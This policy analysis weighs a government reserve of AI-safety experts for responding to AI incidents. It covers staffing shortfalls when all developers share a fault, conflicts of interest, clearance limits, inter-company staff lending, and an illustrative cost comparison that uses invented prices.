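| A common fault at all three | 20 |
| The same fault, with 8 members already investigating it as evaluators | 12 |

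The reserve shrinks to a quarter of its size when the government needs it most. The Institute for Law & AI recognises part of the problem, noting that an employer can end a loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act at any time and that a crisis makes employers less willing to lend. Job protection would stop a company from punishing a reservist for leaving, but it wouldn't give the company someone else to do her work.

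One reply is that an expert who stays with her employer is still working on the crisis. This is a good answer when her employer is the only company in trouble, since she knows its systems and should probably stay. But the government would then depend on her employer's account of what went wrong, and it would lose her help entirely if it had planned to send her somewhere else.

A better approach is for an AI reserve to publish the number of members who could come if all the leading developers were in trouble, in this case 12 to 20, and plan around that number. The American military similarly screens its reservists and can remove people whose civilian jobs would be essential in an emergency. The compact between the states also lets a state keep whatever it needs to protect itself.

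The reserve could also limit how many members come from each developer. The institute considers government-funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND the easiest source in the near term, because many of their staff already have clearances. These staff have less daily experience with the newest models, but they are more likely to be available, which seems worth some loss of skill in a crisis that affects the whole industry.

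None of these replies increases the total number of experts. Only training does that, and it takes years. In the meantime, reservists can keep their time for work that needs their expertise. Anthropic took a similar approach when product engineers took over ordinary security repairs. Reservists can also leave some of the sorting to AI tools if somebody checks it.

### Conflicts of interest, secrecy and skills that go stale

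If an Anthropic employee with a large shareholding in the company joins an investigation of OpenAI, she may see a rival's secrets and help decide whether the rival's best model stays switched off. OpenAI would have reason to doubt her impartiality even if she behaved perfectly.

The Institute for Law & AI would reduce this problem by making reservists "special government employees", who face somewhat lighter rules because they serve briefly. Agencies could also keep them away from particular documents and decisions, and limit them to technical tasks. The institute's argument that a few days of service leave little opportunity for self-dealing is only half convincing, because a reservist can read a valuable secret in an afternoon. The simplest safeguard would be to keep reservists out of any investigation inside a direct competitor of their employer and use them for crises elsewhere, although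 this would shrink the reserve further.

Secrecy excludes many qualified people because ordinary clearances are open only to citizens, and non-citizens received 59 percent of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. The institute leaves this problem to later research. It could be partly solved by having cleared experts handle intelligence while others study an ordinary copy of the model or look for the same flaw in public systems. This would have worked for much of the investigation in 2026, but it wouldn't help with the false alarms in the military scenario, where nearly all the evidence would be secret.

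Members of a reserve are better able to keep their skills current than a permanent team, because they work with new models every day, but the list of members also has to be kept up to date. The Institute for Law & AI observes that the supply of talent changes noticeably from quarter to quarter as researchers change jobs. Someone who enrolled as an expert on containing agents might be managing a product team a year later. Two exercises a year would reveal most such changes. The office would then have to drop members who no longer had the right skills, which is unpleasant when they are volunteers.

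### Companies that lend to each other

Companies could also help each other without waiting for a government. American electricity companies have a cyber mutual assistance programme that lets them lend each other security specialists. AI developers have cooperated in a more limited way. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the safety of the other's public models and published the results.

Lending testers is easier than lending investigators, because testers can often work through the normal connection to a model, while investigators have to read internal logs. OpenAI made a much larger commitment in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI and to help it instead. OpenAI has not had to keep that promise, and it wouldn't cover an ordinary emergency.

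Suppose three developers can each spare four specialists, and an emergency takes six. A developer working alone would be two people short in any emergency. If the three agree to lend each other staff, they have 12 specialists to share, enough for two emergencies at once. Three simultaneous emergencies would take 18, leaving them six people short in total, the same as without the agreement.

Lending safety staff between companies helps when one of them has bad luck, but not when they all share the same fault. It would also let companies see their rivals' systems, and competition lawyers might object to such close cooperation. A workable agreement could let the lender refuse, make the borrower pay, and restrict borrowed staff to containing the incident. Rivals have a selfish reason to join, because a disaster at one developer would probably bring new restrictions on all of them. But a company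 also gains customers while its competitor is shut down, and it is hard to say which motive would be stronger during an incident.

### What it costs to wait for help

Keeping spare staff costs money every day, while calling up reservists costs money only in an emergency but takes time. Suppose a permanent specialist costs $2 million a year, and a reservist costs $60,000 a year for training, clearance and administration, plus $30,000 for each day of service. The reservist's daily rate is more than three times a permanent specialist's cost per working day, to allow for disruption to the reservist's normal job.

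| Team of 10, with one 20-day crisis a year | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| All permanent | $20 million |
| All reservists | $6.6 million |
| 2 permanent, 8 reservists | $9.3 million |

At these invented prices, a reservist is cheaper than a permanent specialist if the government needs that person for less than about 65 days a year. This supports keeping a reserve for rare crises, but not for a country or company that has a crisis every month.

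The reservists save $13.4 million, but a permanent team would be cheaper if the reservists arrived two days later and each day of delay caused more than $6.7 million of damage. An attack on a power grid could easily cause that much damage, but most of the episodes that developers were reviewing in September 2026 probably didn't.

The mixed team costs $2.7 million more than the reserve alone, but two of its members already know the agency's systems. They can start containing the incident on the first day and tell the other eight what to bring.
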